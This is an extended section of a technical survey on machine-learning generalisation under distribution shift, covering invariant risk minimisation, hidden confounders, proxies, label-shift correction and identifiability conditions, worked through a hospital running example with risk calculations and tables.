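A worst-case predictor has to work in all new environments at once. We don't need one if the new hospital can supply unlabeled inputs that show what has changed. In the running example, the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ equals $a$. We could estimate $a$ from the new hospital's records and use the best weights for that value, which would lower the risk at $a = -1$ from 1 to 0.5.

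*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) develops a more modest version of this idea. Its method chooses which inputs to use, based on summaries of the unlabelled data such as variances and correlations, but does not adjust the coefficients. It learns this rule from many training environments, some of which must contain shifts that make a spurious feature unreliable. In simulations and two applications, it predicted better than any fixed choice of inputs, although the gain was small for census incomes.

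The approach fails when different shifts change the inputs in the same way but require different predictors, as Zuo and Wang also prove for linear models. This happens in the confounded version of the running example, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated and the variance of $X_2$ is $c^2 + 1$. We can therefore find the size of $c$ from unlabelled data, but not its sign, and the best weight on $X_2$ is $0.5$ for $c = 1$ and $-0.5$ for $c = -1$. If both signs are possible, we cannot tell from the new hospital's inputs which weight to use, and $(1, 0)$ is again the ideal linear predictor.

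## Checking that a fixed relationship exists: hidden causes, confounded causes and inputs caused by the label

So far, the average label given $X_1$ has been the same in every environment, and we only had to decide whether to use $X_2$ as well. Often no input has such a fixed relationship with the label. An unobserved variable may influence both the cause and the label, some causes may be missing from the data, or the label may cause all the inputs. A method that requires invariance may then return a constant predictor, even though better predictors for new environments exist.

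### A confounder that acts on the cause

In the running example, the exposure $X_1$ is independent of everything else that affects the severity $Y$. Suppose instead that an unrecorded variable $H$, such as poverty, influences both:

$$X_1 = cH + U, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon$$

Here $H$, $U$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. Only $c$, the strength of the link between poverty and exposure, differs between hospitals. Raising someone's exposure by 1 raises the severity by 1 everywhere, but the regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ has the slope

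$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X_1, Y)}{\text{Var}(X_1)} = \frac{c^2 + 1 + c}{c^2 + 1} = 1 + \frac{c}{1+c^2}$$

The regression coefficient on exposure is 1.5 at $c = 1$ and 0.5 at $c = -1$. At $c = 1$, a patient with high exposure is probably also poor, so the coefficient includes part of the effect of poverty. At $c = -1$, exposed patients tend to be better off, so the coefficient understates the effect of exposure.

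The predictor $(1+d)X_1$ has the error $(1 - cd)H - dU + \varepsilon$, so its risk is

$$R_c(d) = (1 - cd)^2 + d^2 + 1$$

The causal slope ($d = 0$) has a risk of 2 in every hospital, so it is an equal-risk predictor, meaning one with the same expected loss in every environment. It is not an invariant predictor, because refitting the slope would lower the risk in any hospital where $c$ is not 0, for example to 1.5 at $c = 1$.

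IRM cannot find the causal slope. If the training hospitals have $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, $X_1$ has the same distribution in both, but the average label given $X_1$ is $1.5X_1$ in one and $0.5X_1$ in the other. For any representation $\Phi(X_1)$, the average label given $\Phi$ is then 1.5 times the average of $X_1$ given $\Phi$ in one hospital and 0.5 times it in the other, and the two agree only if that average is 0. The only invariant predictor is therefore the constant 0, with risk 6 at $c = 1$ and 2 at $c = -1$.

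The causal slope can still be ideal. If $c$ can be 0, it is ideal by the theorem of Christiansen and colleagues, because setting $c = 0$ is a confounding-removing intervention. It is also ideal if $c$ can be either $-1$ or $1$, because the average of the two risks is $2 + 2d^2$ and no nonlinear function does better than the causal slope. The same is true if $c$ is unbounded, because any nonzero $d$ then makes the worst-case risk infinite. But if $c$ stays between 0.5 and 2, the ideal slope is 1.4, with a worst-case risk of 1.8.

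| Slope | $c=-1$ | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10/7 (ERM on $c=1$ and $c=2$) | 3.22 | 2.18 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| 5/3 | 4.22 | 2.44 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Best for each $c$ separately | 1.50 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

We can recognise this situation by fitting the regression separately in each training hospital. If the fits differ for every choice of inputs, no subset of the inputs gives an invariant predictor, but we cannot tell why from the fits alone. At both $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, the variance of $X_1$ is 2 and the variance around the regression line is 1.5. A model with no confounder, in which the effect of the exposure changes from 1.5 to 0.5, would produce exactly the same data. The analyst has to know from another source whether something unrecorded influences both the exposure and the disease.

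Matching fits do not prove that a relationship is fixed either. The fitted slope is 1.4 at both $c = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, so data from two such hospitals would suggest a fixed relationship, but using that slope in a new hospital with $c = -1$ gives a risk of 3.12.

### Recovering the causal slope

An instrument is an observed variable that influences $X_1$, is independent of $H$, and affects $Y$ only through $X_1$. Suppose health authorities randomly assign a programme $A$ that changes the exposure, so that $X_1 = A + cH + U$. Then $\text{Cov}(A, Y) = \text{Cov}(A, X_1)$, and their ratio is the causal slope of 1 for every $c$. The hospital can serve as the instrument if hospitals differ in average exposure but not in anything else that affects average severity. In the example above, every variable has mean 0 in every hospital, so comparing hospital averages gives no information about the slope.

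Equal-risk methods need no instrument. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *When Shift Happens*, adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_k(f) + \lambda\, \text{Var}\big(\{R_k(f)\}_{k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\big)$$

With a large $\lambda$, this method selects the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk. In the confounded example, the risks at $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal if $d = 0$ or $d = 2/(c_1 + c_2)$. For $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, only $d = 0$ remains, so the method finds the causal slope. ERM also finds it if half the data come from each hospital, but it gives a slope of 1.4 if 90% come from $c = 1$.

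For training hospitals with $c = 1$ and $c = 2$, a slope of 5/3 also gives equal risks, both 14/9. The method selects this slope because the causal slope has a higher risk of 2, but at a hospital with $c = -1$ the selected slope has a risk of 4.22. If a third training hospital has a different $c$, only the causal slope of 1 gives equal risks at all three.

The method also requires the label to be equally noisy everywhere. If the hospital with $c = -1$ records severity with an extra error of variance 1, the slope that equalizes the risks at $c = 1$ and $c = -1$ is 0.75.

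*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) equalizes the gradients of the loss instead of the losses, and stresses that the result depends on how the training environments differ. In the example, no slope equalizes the gradients at $c = 1$ and $c = -1$. If the hospitals instead share one value of $c$ and shift $X_1$ by different constants, equalizing the gradients gives the causal slope for a predictor without an intercept.

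Instrumental variable methods use changes in the exposure, whereas *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in how the outcome arises. The method first estimates the average label as a function of $X_1$ in each environment, then subtracts one environment's function from the others. A causal effect that is linear and the same in every environment cancels in these differences, which the paper calls contrasts. The method then regresses $Y$ on $X_1$ while adjusting for the contrasts and the environment.

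For example, suppose the confounder adds a bias proportional to $X_1^2$, and its strength differs between two hospitals. The contrast is then also proportional to $X_1^2$, so patients with exposures of $2$ and $-2$ have the same contrast. Within a hospital, these patients also have the same bias, so the difference in their average severity, divided by 4, is the causal slope.

Schur and colleagues prove that the procedure works if the contrasts determine the bias and the exposure still varies among patients with the same contrasts. The second condition fails in the example with $c = 1$ and $c = -1$. The contrast there is $1.5X_1 - 0.5X_1 = X_1$, so patients with the same contrast have the same exposure. An analyst can check the second condition in the data but not the first.

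### Unobserved causes and proxies

The confounded example is a case of a more general problem. If $H$ is an unobserved cause of the label, the distribution of the label given the observed cause is

$$P_k(Y \mid X_1) = \int P(Y \mid X_1, H = h)\; P_k(H = h \mid X_1)\, dh$$

The first factor describes how the causes produce the label, and it can be the same in every environment. The second gives the distribution of the hidden cause for a given value of the observed one. If it changes between environments, the left-hand side generally changes too. A hidden cause does no harm if it is independent of the observed causes and has the same distribution in every environment. It then acts as noise, like $e$ in the running example.

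Inputs that are not causes can make up for part of the missing information. A laboratory measurement, for instance, may be a proxy for a physiological state that nobody observes directly, meaning that it carries information about that state. Zuo and Wang study this in a simulation. In the notation used here, their model is

$$Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = H - X_1 + n$$

where all the noise terms and causes have variance 1, and $X_2$ is the proxy for $H$. If $H$ has mean $\mu$ in some environment, the average label is $X_1 + \mu$ given $X_1$ alone, and $(3X_1 + X_2 + \mu)/2$ given both inputs. When $\mu$ changes between environments, no subset of the inputs is invariant, and a method that requires invariance falls back on a constant.

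Zuo and Wang compare a predictor that uses only $X_1$ with one that uses both inputs, each fitted to the pooled data. They shift the mean of $H$, or add noise to $X_1$ or to $X_2$. Let $\beta$ be the weight on $X_2$ in the pooled fit, $m$ the distance between the mean of $H$ in the new environment and its mean in the training data, and $q$ the variance of $n$. The risks are

$$R(X_1) = 1 + m^2 + 1, \qquad R(X_1, X_2) = (1-\beta)^2(1+m^2) + \beta^2 q + 1$$

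The proxy removes part of the error due to $H$ and adds some of its own noise. It helps as long as

$$q < \frac{2-\beta}{\beta}\,(1 + m^2)$$

For $\beta = \tfrac12$ and $m = 0$, the limit is $q = 3$. A shift in the mean of $H$ makes the proxy more useful, and extra noise in $X_1$ leaves the comparison unchanged. The proxy can become harmful only if it gets noisier. Since $q = \text{Var}(X_2) - \text{Var}(X_1) - 1$, we can check whether this has happened using unlabelled inputs from the new environment.

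### Learning when to trust a proxy

In practice we do not know the structural model, so Zuo and Wang's method learns from the training environments when to use the proxy. It fits one predictor to the pooled data for each candidate subset of inputs and measures each predictor's risk in every training environment. It then trains a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose the predictor with the lowest risk for a given summary of the inputs.

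In the simulation with 20 training environments per type of shift, the average squared error was 2.11 with the selector, 2.29 when always using the proxy and 3.38 when never using it. When no training environment disturbed the proxy, the selector did no better than always using it (2.42 for both). With very noisy labels and only five examples per training environment, the selector did worse (3.96 against 3.34).

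A theorem bounds how far the learned selector's average risk can exceed that of the best selector in the class searched. With $m$ training environments of $n$ examples each and losses between 0 and $B$, the excess is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$4r_m + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} + 2a_n + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

Here $r_m$ measures how flexible the class is, $a_n$ is the error from estimating risks with $n$ examples, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error left by an imperfect search. The theorem assumes that the training environments and the new one are random draws from the same population. It therefore bounds the average risk over new environments, but not the risk in the worst one.

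Even the best selector fails when different shifts change the inputs in the same way. Suppose $\beta = \tfrac12$ and the variance of either $H$ or $n$ rises from 1 to 7. In both cases $X_2$ has variance 9 and covariance $-1$ with $X_1$, so the inputs have the same distribution. The predictor with the proxy has a risk of 3 either way. The predictor without it has a risk of 8 if $H$ became more variable and 2 if the proxy became noisier. To choose between the predictors, the analyst has to know which change is possible.

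A more flexible alternative is a model whose weights all vary with the summary. In the same simulation, its error was 1.81, compared with 2.11 for the selector. But when five irrelevant inputs were added, its error was 2.35 and the selector's was 2.14, because the flexible model had to learn how each additional weight changes. It also did worse than the selector when the shifts in training were much weaker than those in the test.

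One of the two applications predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables, with each day as an environment. The mean squared error was 35.08 for least squares, 33.78 for the selector and 30.37 for the fully adaptive model. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the inputs and had an error of 47.44.

Zuo and Wang predicted the incomes of 1.66 million people in the American census survey, treating each state as an environment. The errors were 0.6134 for the adaptive model, 0.6140 for a version of the selector that weights the inputs, and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.02 between groups of states. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summaries with fixed ones, the adaptive model's error rose to 1.18, mainly because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range in the training data. The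 selector's error was 0.6152.

### What must be known about the new environment

Reddy and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that when the distribution of a hidden confounder changes, a model has to learn relationships specific to each environment, and that invariant ones are not enough. Their argument uses mutual information: $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the same quantity when $C$ is already known. Let $E$ be the environment, $\phi$ the features that a model extracts and $\hat Y$ its prediction. The information that the prediction carries about the label is

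$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) + I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)\big]$$

The first term is the information the features carry within environments, and the second is the information the prediction does not use. The bracket combines four kinds of shift between environments. Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracket is zero when a confounder influences inputs that are all causes or all effects of the label. In that case, maximizing predictive information means maximizing the information within environments.

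The general formula is correct, but the simplification holds only in a special case. The paper derives it from two inequalities, which for inputs that cause the label are $I(\phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\phi;E)$ and $I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \phi)$. The chain rule for mutual information states that

$$I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y) = I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)$$

The inequalities imply that the left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0, so both are 0. The features then carry as much information about the label when the environment is unknown as when it is known, so there is nothing to gain from knowing the environment.

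In the confounded example with $c = 1$ and $c = -1$ (counting $c$ as part of the confounder), the relationship between $X_1$ and the label depends on the environment. $X_1$ has the same distribution in both hospitals, so $I(X_1;E) = 0$, but $I(X_1;E \mid Y)$ is positive. The input carries 0.60 bits about the label on average when the hospital is known, and less when it is not. A predictor can use this extra information only if the hospital is identified. Its risk is 1.5 with the correct hospital's slope and 3.5 with the other hospital's slope. The causal slope has a risk of 2 and requires no information about the hospital. Unlabelled values of $X_1$ do not help identify the hospital, because their distribution is the same in both.

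Environment-specific relationships therefore help in a new environment only if we can identify which one applies there. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the mean of the confounder differs between environments, which also shifts the mean of the input. A pooled regression gets the direction of the relationship wrong, but adding summaries of each environment's inputs corrects it. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) also estimates the state of the environment first, then combines predictors trained for different states, using an invariant predictor as a guide. A few labelled examples from the new environment would also show which relationship applies.

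A good proxy for the confounder can improve prediction more than knowing the environment. Suppose we also observe $W$, which equals $H$ plus independent noise of variance $\tfrac14$. The predictor $X_1 + 0.8W$ has error $0.2H - 0.8(W - H) + \varepsilon$, so its risk is $0.04 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.2$ for every $c$. Reddy and colleagues likewise found in simulations that adding proxies lowered the squared error. This improvement requires the relationship between the proxy and the confounder to stay the same. In Zuo and Wang's simulation, extra noise in $X_2$ disturbs that relationship.

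The experiments on real data provide weaker support for the theory. Across standard tabular datasets, such as hospital readmission and food stamp receipt, methods with more information within environments and less unused information were also more accurate. But by the paper's formula, the first quantity minus the second is the information that the predictions carry about the label, so we would expect it to increase with accuracy whether or not there is a confounder. The paper also treats measured shifts as evidence of hidden confounding. For seven of the eight datasets, it estimates $I(Y;E \mid X)$ at between 1.88 and 2.13, which cannot be correct because a label with two values carries at most 1 bit. Shifts of every kind can also occur without a confounder, for example when the effect of an input changes.

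### When the label generates all the inputs

In some problems, none of the inputs causes the label. For example, many models estimate a person's or an animal's age from molecular measurements. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that age changes the molecules and not the other way round. A method that looks for causes of the label therefore has none to find among these inputs.

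Let $Y$ be normal with mean 0 and variance $t$, and let $X = Y + n$, where $n$ has variance 1. The best predictor of $Y$ has the slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{t}{t+1}$$

which is 0.5 for $t = 1$ and 0.8 for $t = 4$. In a population where the label varies more, a high measurement is more likely to reflect a high label than noise. The distribution of $X$ given $Y$ does not change. It is normal with mean $Y$ and variance 1 whatever $t$ is. The relationship is thus fixed from label to input, but not in the direction that the predictor needs, and IRM tests only the latter.

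The risk of the predictor $bX$ is $(1-b)^2t + b^2$. This rises with $t$ unless $b = 1$, so if $t$ can be at most $T$, the ideal predictor is the one fitted to $t = T$. With $T = 4$, its slope is 0.8 and its risk is 0.8 at $t = 4$ and 0.68 at $t = 1$. The predictor $X$ has a risk of 1 for every $t$, so it is an equal-risk predictor, and it is ideal when $t$ has no upper limit. Always predicting 0 has a risk of $t$.

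Unlabelled inputs are more useful here than a worst-case predictor. If we know from training that the noise has variance 1, then $t = \text{Var}(X) - 1$. If $X$ has variance 5 in the new environment, then $t = 4$ and the right slope is 0.8. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that unlabelled inputs can improve a predictor when the label causes the inputs, because the distribution of the inputs then contains information about the label.

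### Correcting for label shift

Label shift is a change in the distribution of the label while the distribution of the inputs given the label stays the same. For a label with separate classes, Bayes' rule gives the correction. If $P_s$ is the training distribution and $P_t$ the new one, then

$$P_t(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P_t(y)}{P_s(y)}\, P_s(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model trained at a pneumonia prevalence of 34.2% gives a patient a 50% probability of pneumonia. For a hospital with a prevalence of 1.2%, we multiply the probability of pneumonia by $1.2/34.2$ and the probability of no pneumonia by $98.8/65.8$. We then rescale the two results to sum to 1, which gives a 2.3% probability of pneumonia. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) states that this correction is exact when the original probabilities are correct for the training population and every class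 in the new population occurs in training.

We can often estimate the new prevalence without labels. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 17% of the patients in the new hospital, the prevalence $p$ satisfies $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.17$, so $p = 0.1$. The estimate becomes unstable when the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at similar rates. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) recommends this kind of estimate when there are enough unlabelled inputs and the classifier separates the classes well. Otherwise, an analyst can propose a correction from outside knowledge and test it as labels arrive.

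Even plenty of unlabelled data is sometimes not enough. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines a case in which the new cohort's annotation standard had no way to record one of the classes. The procedures the paper tested did not detect this, so the information had to come from the cohort's documentation.

With labelled data from several environments, we can test for label shift by comparing the inputs of patients with the same label across environments. The data in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues would fail this test, because images of sick patients looked different at the two hospitals due to the metal tokens and the scanners. Correcting for prevalence would not remove the network's reliance on these differences.

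### Finding features with a stable link to the label

When only some features of the input have a fixed distribution given the label, a predictor can be built on those features. In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) assume that the label and a second factor $Z$, such as the background of a photograph, both cause the input. They also assume that an unobserved confounder links $Z$ to the label, and that only the confounder's distribution changes between environments. They look for a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to $Z$, meaning that its output would be the same if $Z$ had been different. Such a predictor would give the same answer for the same cow on grass and on sand.

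Jiang and Veitch restate a theorem by Veitch and colleagues (2021) about the case where the label has the same distribution in every environment. In that case, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in one environment also has the lowest risk of all such predictors in the others. The part of the input that $Z$ does not affect has a fixed distribution given the label. If the label's distribution is also fixed, then the joint distribution of this part and the label is fixed, and this part also gives an invariant predictor in the IRM sense. If the label's distribution changes, we can apply the label-shift correction to this part.

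Since $Z$ is unobserved, their method learns two sets of features together. The output $g(X)$ is meant to use only the stable part of the input, and the features $h(X)$ the unstable part. The predictor for environment $k$ is

$$f_k(X) = g(X) + M_k\, h(X)$$

where only the matrix $M_k$ differs between environments. The assumed graph implies that $g(X)$ and $h(X)$ are independent given the label. The method enforces a weaker condition, that they are uncorrelated given the label on average. This does not guarantee that it separates the two parts correctly, and the paper offers no formal guarantee for the learned predictor.

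In a simulation, a stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time. An unstable one agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the training environments, but 10% in the test environment. ERM classified 10% of the test examples correctly, while IRM and the new method classified 75% correctly. Refitting the last layer on ten labelled examples from the test environment raised the new method's accuracy to 89%, because the method had learned the unstable feature and refitting could reverse its sign. IRM had discarded that feature, and its accuracy after refitting was 74%.

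The method also did better than ERM on tumour images from an unseen hospital (77.7% correct against 70.8%). It did worse (62.1% against 65.4%) when both were trained on paintings, cartoons and photographs and tested on sketches. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training environments, which all contain colour, are too similar to reveal that colour is an unstable feature.

Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, also require the features to be independent of the environment given the label. They report 84.4% on the same collection of tumour images, compared with 65.5% for the best other method they tested. Since ordinary ERM reached 70.8% in Jiang and Veitch's experiment, much of this margin may come from weak baselines.

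### Learning which shifts to resist from unlabelled data

Labels are often available from only a few environments. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, show that inputs from other environments can then make a predictor more robust. In their model, each environment $k$ adds a disturbance to the inputs:

$$X = f_0(Y, U, \varepsilon_X) + \varepsilon_k$$

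The disturbance $\varepsilon_k$ is independent of the label and of the confounder $U$. The error of a linear predictor is $Y - b^\top f_0 - b^\top\varepsilon_k$, so its risk is a part that is the same in every environment plus $b^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k\varepsilon_k^\top]\,b$. To protect the predictor, it is enough to know in which directions the disturbances vary, and these directions show up in the inputs alone. Anchor regression penalizes shifts in the average error, which requires labels. Here the label does not shift, so a penalty on shifts in the average prediction is sufficient:

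$$\min_b\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma\, b^\top \text{Var}(K)\, b$$

$K$ contains the average inputs of each environment, and $\text{Var}(K)$ is their covariance across environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the solution has the smallest worst-case risk among linear predictors when the disturbances can exceed those in the labelled data by up to $\gamma\,\text{Var}(K)$. A second version penalizes directions in which the variance of the inputs changes.

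For example, suppose we have two measurements of a label with variance 1, each with independent noise of variance 1. Hospitals add different constants to the second measurement, and the only hospital with labels adds 0. ERM gives both measurements a weight of $1/3$. If the constants have variance 1 across hospitals and $\gamma = 2$, the penalized weights are $3/7$ and $1/7$. Compared with ERM, these weights reduce the worst-case risk from 0.56 to 0.43 for constants up to $\sqrt{2}$ in size, but increase the risk without any shift from 0.33 to 0.39.

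Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the first version on an optical apparatus whose light sources they could change. Its error was lower than or similar to that of pooled regression, anchor regression and a method that minimizes the largest training risk, and its advantage was greatest with few labelled environments. They used the second version to predict changes in the volume of blood pumped per heartbeat, using arterial pressure curves from 128 patients and treating each patient as an environment. It had lower errors than the other methods they tried, especially for the patients who were hardest to predict.

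Choosing $\gamma$ remains difficult, as a value tuned on the test patients did clearly better. The method also assumes that the label has the same distribution everywhere, which excludes label shift. Average blood volume differs between patients in the data, so Saengkyongam and colleagues subtracted each patient's averages from the inputs and labels. To predict absolute volumes, a doctor would first need a reference measurement for each new patient.

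## Checking that the training environments single out the right predictor: linear models

Even when a fixed relationship exists and the predictor based on it is ideal, IRM can return a different predictor. IRM tests invariance only in the training environments, and a predictor can be invariant across them by coincidence. For linear models, we can work out when this happens and how many environments are needed to prevent it.

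### A false invariant predictor in the running example

A linear predictor $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ passes the IRM test in a hospital if the product of prediction and error averages to zero. In the running example, $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance $2a^2+1$ and their covariance is $a$. Their covariances with $Y$ are $1$ and $2a$. The condition is therefore

$$b_1^2 + 2a\,b_1b_2 + (2a^2+1)\,b_2^2 = b_1 + 2a\,b_2$$

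Each hospital gives one such equation, whose solutions form an ellipse in the plane of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Every ellipse passes through $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. For $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, the two ellipses also meet at $(-0.5, 0.5)$, where both sides of the equation equal 0.5 in the first hospital and 1.5 in the second.

This predictor subtracts half the exposure and adds half the dose, which makes no causal sense, yet it is invariant across the training hospitals. Because all the variables are normal, the average severity given the prediction equals the prediction in both hospitals, and even a nonlinear readout could not improve it. This is a coincidence that does not hold outside the training hospitals. At $a = 0$ and $a = -1$, the best readout would multiply the prediction by $-1$.

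| | $a=-1$ | $a=0$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ | $a=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best rescaling of $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

With equal amounts of data from $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, both predictors have an average training risk of 1, so the IRM objective does not favor the right one. If three quarters of the data come from $a = 2$, the false predictor has an average risk of 0.75 and IRM selects it. At $a = -1$, its risk is 6.5, about twice that of the ERM solution $(0.4, 0.4)$.

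Other pairs of hospitals have the same problem. For coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$, subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by $2(a_1 - a_2)b_2$ gives $b_1 + (a_1+a_2)b_2 = 1$. Substituting this back gives the false predictor

$$b_1 = \frac{1 - 2a_1a_2}{1 + a_1^2 + a_2^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{1 + a_1^2 + a_2^2}$$

Its average risk over the two hospitals is always 1, so IRM returns it whenever more of the data comes from the hospital where it does better. The exception is $a_1 = -a_2$, where the formula gives $(1, 0)$, so two hospitals with opposite habits of equal strength are enough to single out the right predictor.

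Any third value of $a$ rules out the false predictor. The false predictor would have to satisfy both $b_1 + (a_1+a_2)b_2 = 1$ and $b_1 + (a_1+a_3)b_2 = 1$, which is possible only if $b_2 = 0$.

Without a third hospital, we can still detect the false predictor by the size of its errors. The predictor $(1,0)$ has an error variance of 1 in both hospitals, while the false one has 1.5 and 0.5. In general, the false predictor's two risks are $1 + (a_2-a_1)b_2$ and $1 - (a_2-a_1)b_2$, which are equal only if $b_2 = 0$. Invariant causal prediction compares the whole distribution of the errors and would reject the false predictor. But this check works only if the label is equally noisy in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it would reject the right predictor in their example, where the noise in the label changes.

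In that example, two environments are enough for IRM. The coefficient $a$ stays at 1, and what changes is the variance $\sigma^2$ of both $X_1$ and $e$. The invariance equation becomes

$$\sigma^2\,(b_1^2 + 2b_1b_2 + 2b_2^2 - b_1 - 2b_2) + b_2^2 = 0$$

This holds at two values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket and $b_2^2$ are both zero, which leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. The number of environments we need therefore depends on what changes between them.

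### The linear model with a mixing matrix

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result for a model in which the causal variables may be hidden inside the inputs:

$$Y = \gamma^\top Z_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X = S\,(Z_1, Z_2)$$

The latent variables $Z_1$ determine the label up to the noise $\varepsilon$, which has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The latent variables $Z_2$ may depend on $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way, and differently in each environment. As Ahuja and colleagues note, this setup covers anti-causal variables, which inherit $\varepsilon$ from the label, and variables that share a confounder with $\varepsilon$. It does not cover the confounded cause of the previous section, because the noise there depends on the cause.

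The mixing map $S$ is a matrix that turns the latent variables into the $d$ observed inputs. We must be able to recover $Z_1$ from the inputs with a matrix $\tilde S$ such that $\tilde S X = Z_1$. The causal predictor then has weights $b^* = \tilde S^\top\gamma$.

In the running example, $S$ is the identity. Suppose the hospital's records instead contain only the sum $X_1 + X_2$ and the difference $X_1 - X_2$. Both columns contain the dose, so selecting columns cannot isolate the exposure. But their average is $X_1$, and the causal predictor is $b^* = (0.5, 0.5)$. IRM is designed to find such combinations when $S$ is unknown.

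For a predictor $b$ and environment $k$, let

$$g_k(b) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[X\,(b^\top X - Y)\big]$$

This vector is half the gradient of the risk, and its entries are the average products of the error with each input. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor $b$ is invariant for some linear representation and readout exactly when $b^\top g_k(b) = 0$ in every training environment. These equations describe the ellipses above.

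### Linear general position

Let $\Sigma_k = \mathbb{E}_k[XX^\top]$ and $c_k = \mathbb{E}_k[X\varepsilon]$. Since $Y = b^{*\top}X + \varepsilon$, we have

$$g_k(b) = \Sigma_k\,(b - b^*) - c_k$$

The rank $r$ of the representation is the number of separate features it passes to the readout. The training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$ if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and, for every $b \neq b^*$, the vectors $g_k(b)$ span a space of more than $d - r$ dimensions. By the theorem, if this condition holds for $r = 1$, $b^*$ is the only nonzero solution of the invariance equations, so a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

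The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other nonzero $b$ satisfies $b^\top g_k(b) = 0$ in every training environment. Then all the vectors $g_k(b)$ are perpendicular to $b$, so they lie in a space of $d-1$ dimensions. But general position requires them to span more than $d-1$ dimensions. The same argument works for larger $r$, except that the vectors must lie in the $(d-r)$-dimensional space that the representation discards.

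In the running example, the vector $g_k$ at the false predictor $(-0.5, 0.5)$ is $(-1,-1)$ for $a = 1$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$ for $a = 2$. These vectors lie on one line, and the false predictor is perpendicular to it. A third hospital with $a = -1$ adds the vector $(-2, 4)$, which is not on this line.

For $r = 1$ the theorem requires more than $2d - 1$ environments, so at least $2d$. For a single $b$, $d$ environments would usually be enough for the vectors $g_k(b)$ to span all $d$ dimensions. But the condition has to hold for every $b$. For $m$ vectors to lie in a space of $d - 1$ dimensions, they must satisfy $m - d + 1$ independent constraints, and adjusting the $d$ coordinates of $b$ can in general satisfy at most $d$ of them. With $m \geq 2d$ environments there are at least $d + 1$ constraints, so in general no $b$ satisfies them all.

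A representation of higher rank needs fewer environments, because the readout can reweight several features and each environment tests all the weights. With ten inputs, the theorem requires 20 environments for $r = 1$, 8 for $r = 5$ and 2 for $r = 10$. At full rank, the representation keeps all the information in the inputs, and the test is whether the ordinary regression on all inputs has the same coefficients in every environment.

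### What the theorem leaves open

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it often requires more environments than are needed. The theorem requires four environments for two inputs, but three values of $a$ were enough in the running example. The running example is never in linear general position, however many hospitals there are, because at $b = (2, 0)$ the vector $g_k(b)$ is $(1, 0)$ for every $a$, so the vectors span only one dimension. This failure doesn't matter because $(2,0)$ is not perpendicular to $(1,0)$, so it does not satisfy the invariance equations.

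In the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, with enough environments, the covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never violate it. This result is less reassuring for environments that share a structural model, because their covariance matrices are not random draws of this kind. Usually only a few equations change between environments, and the rest of the covariance structure stays the same.

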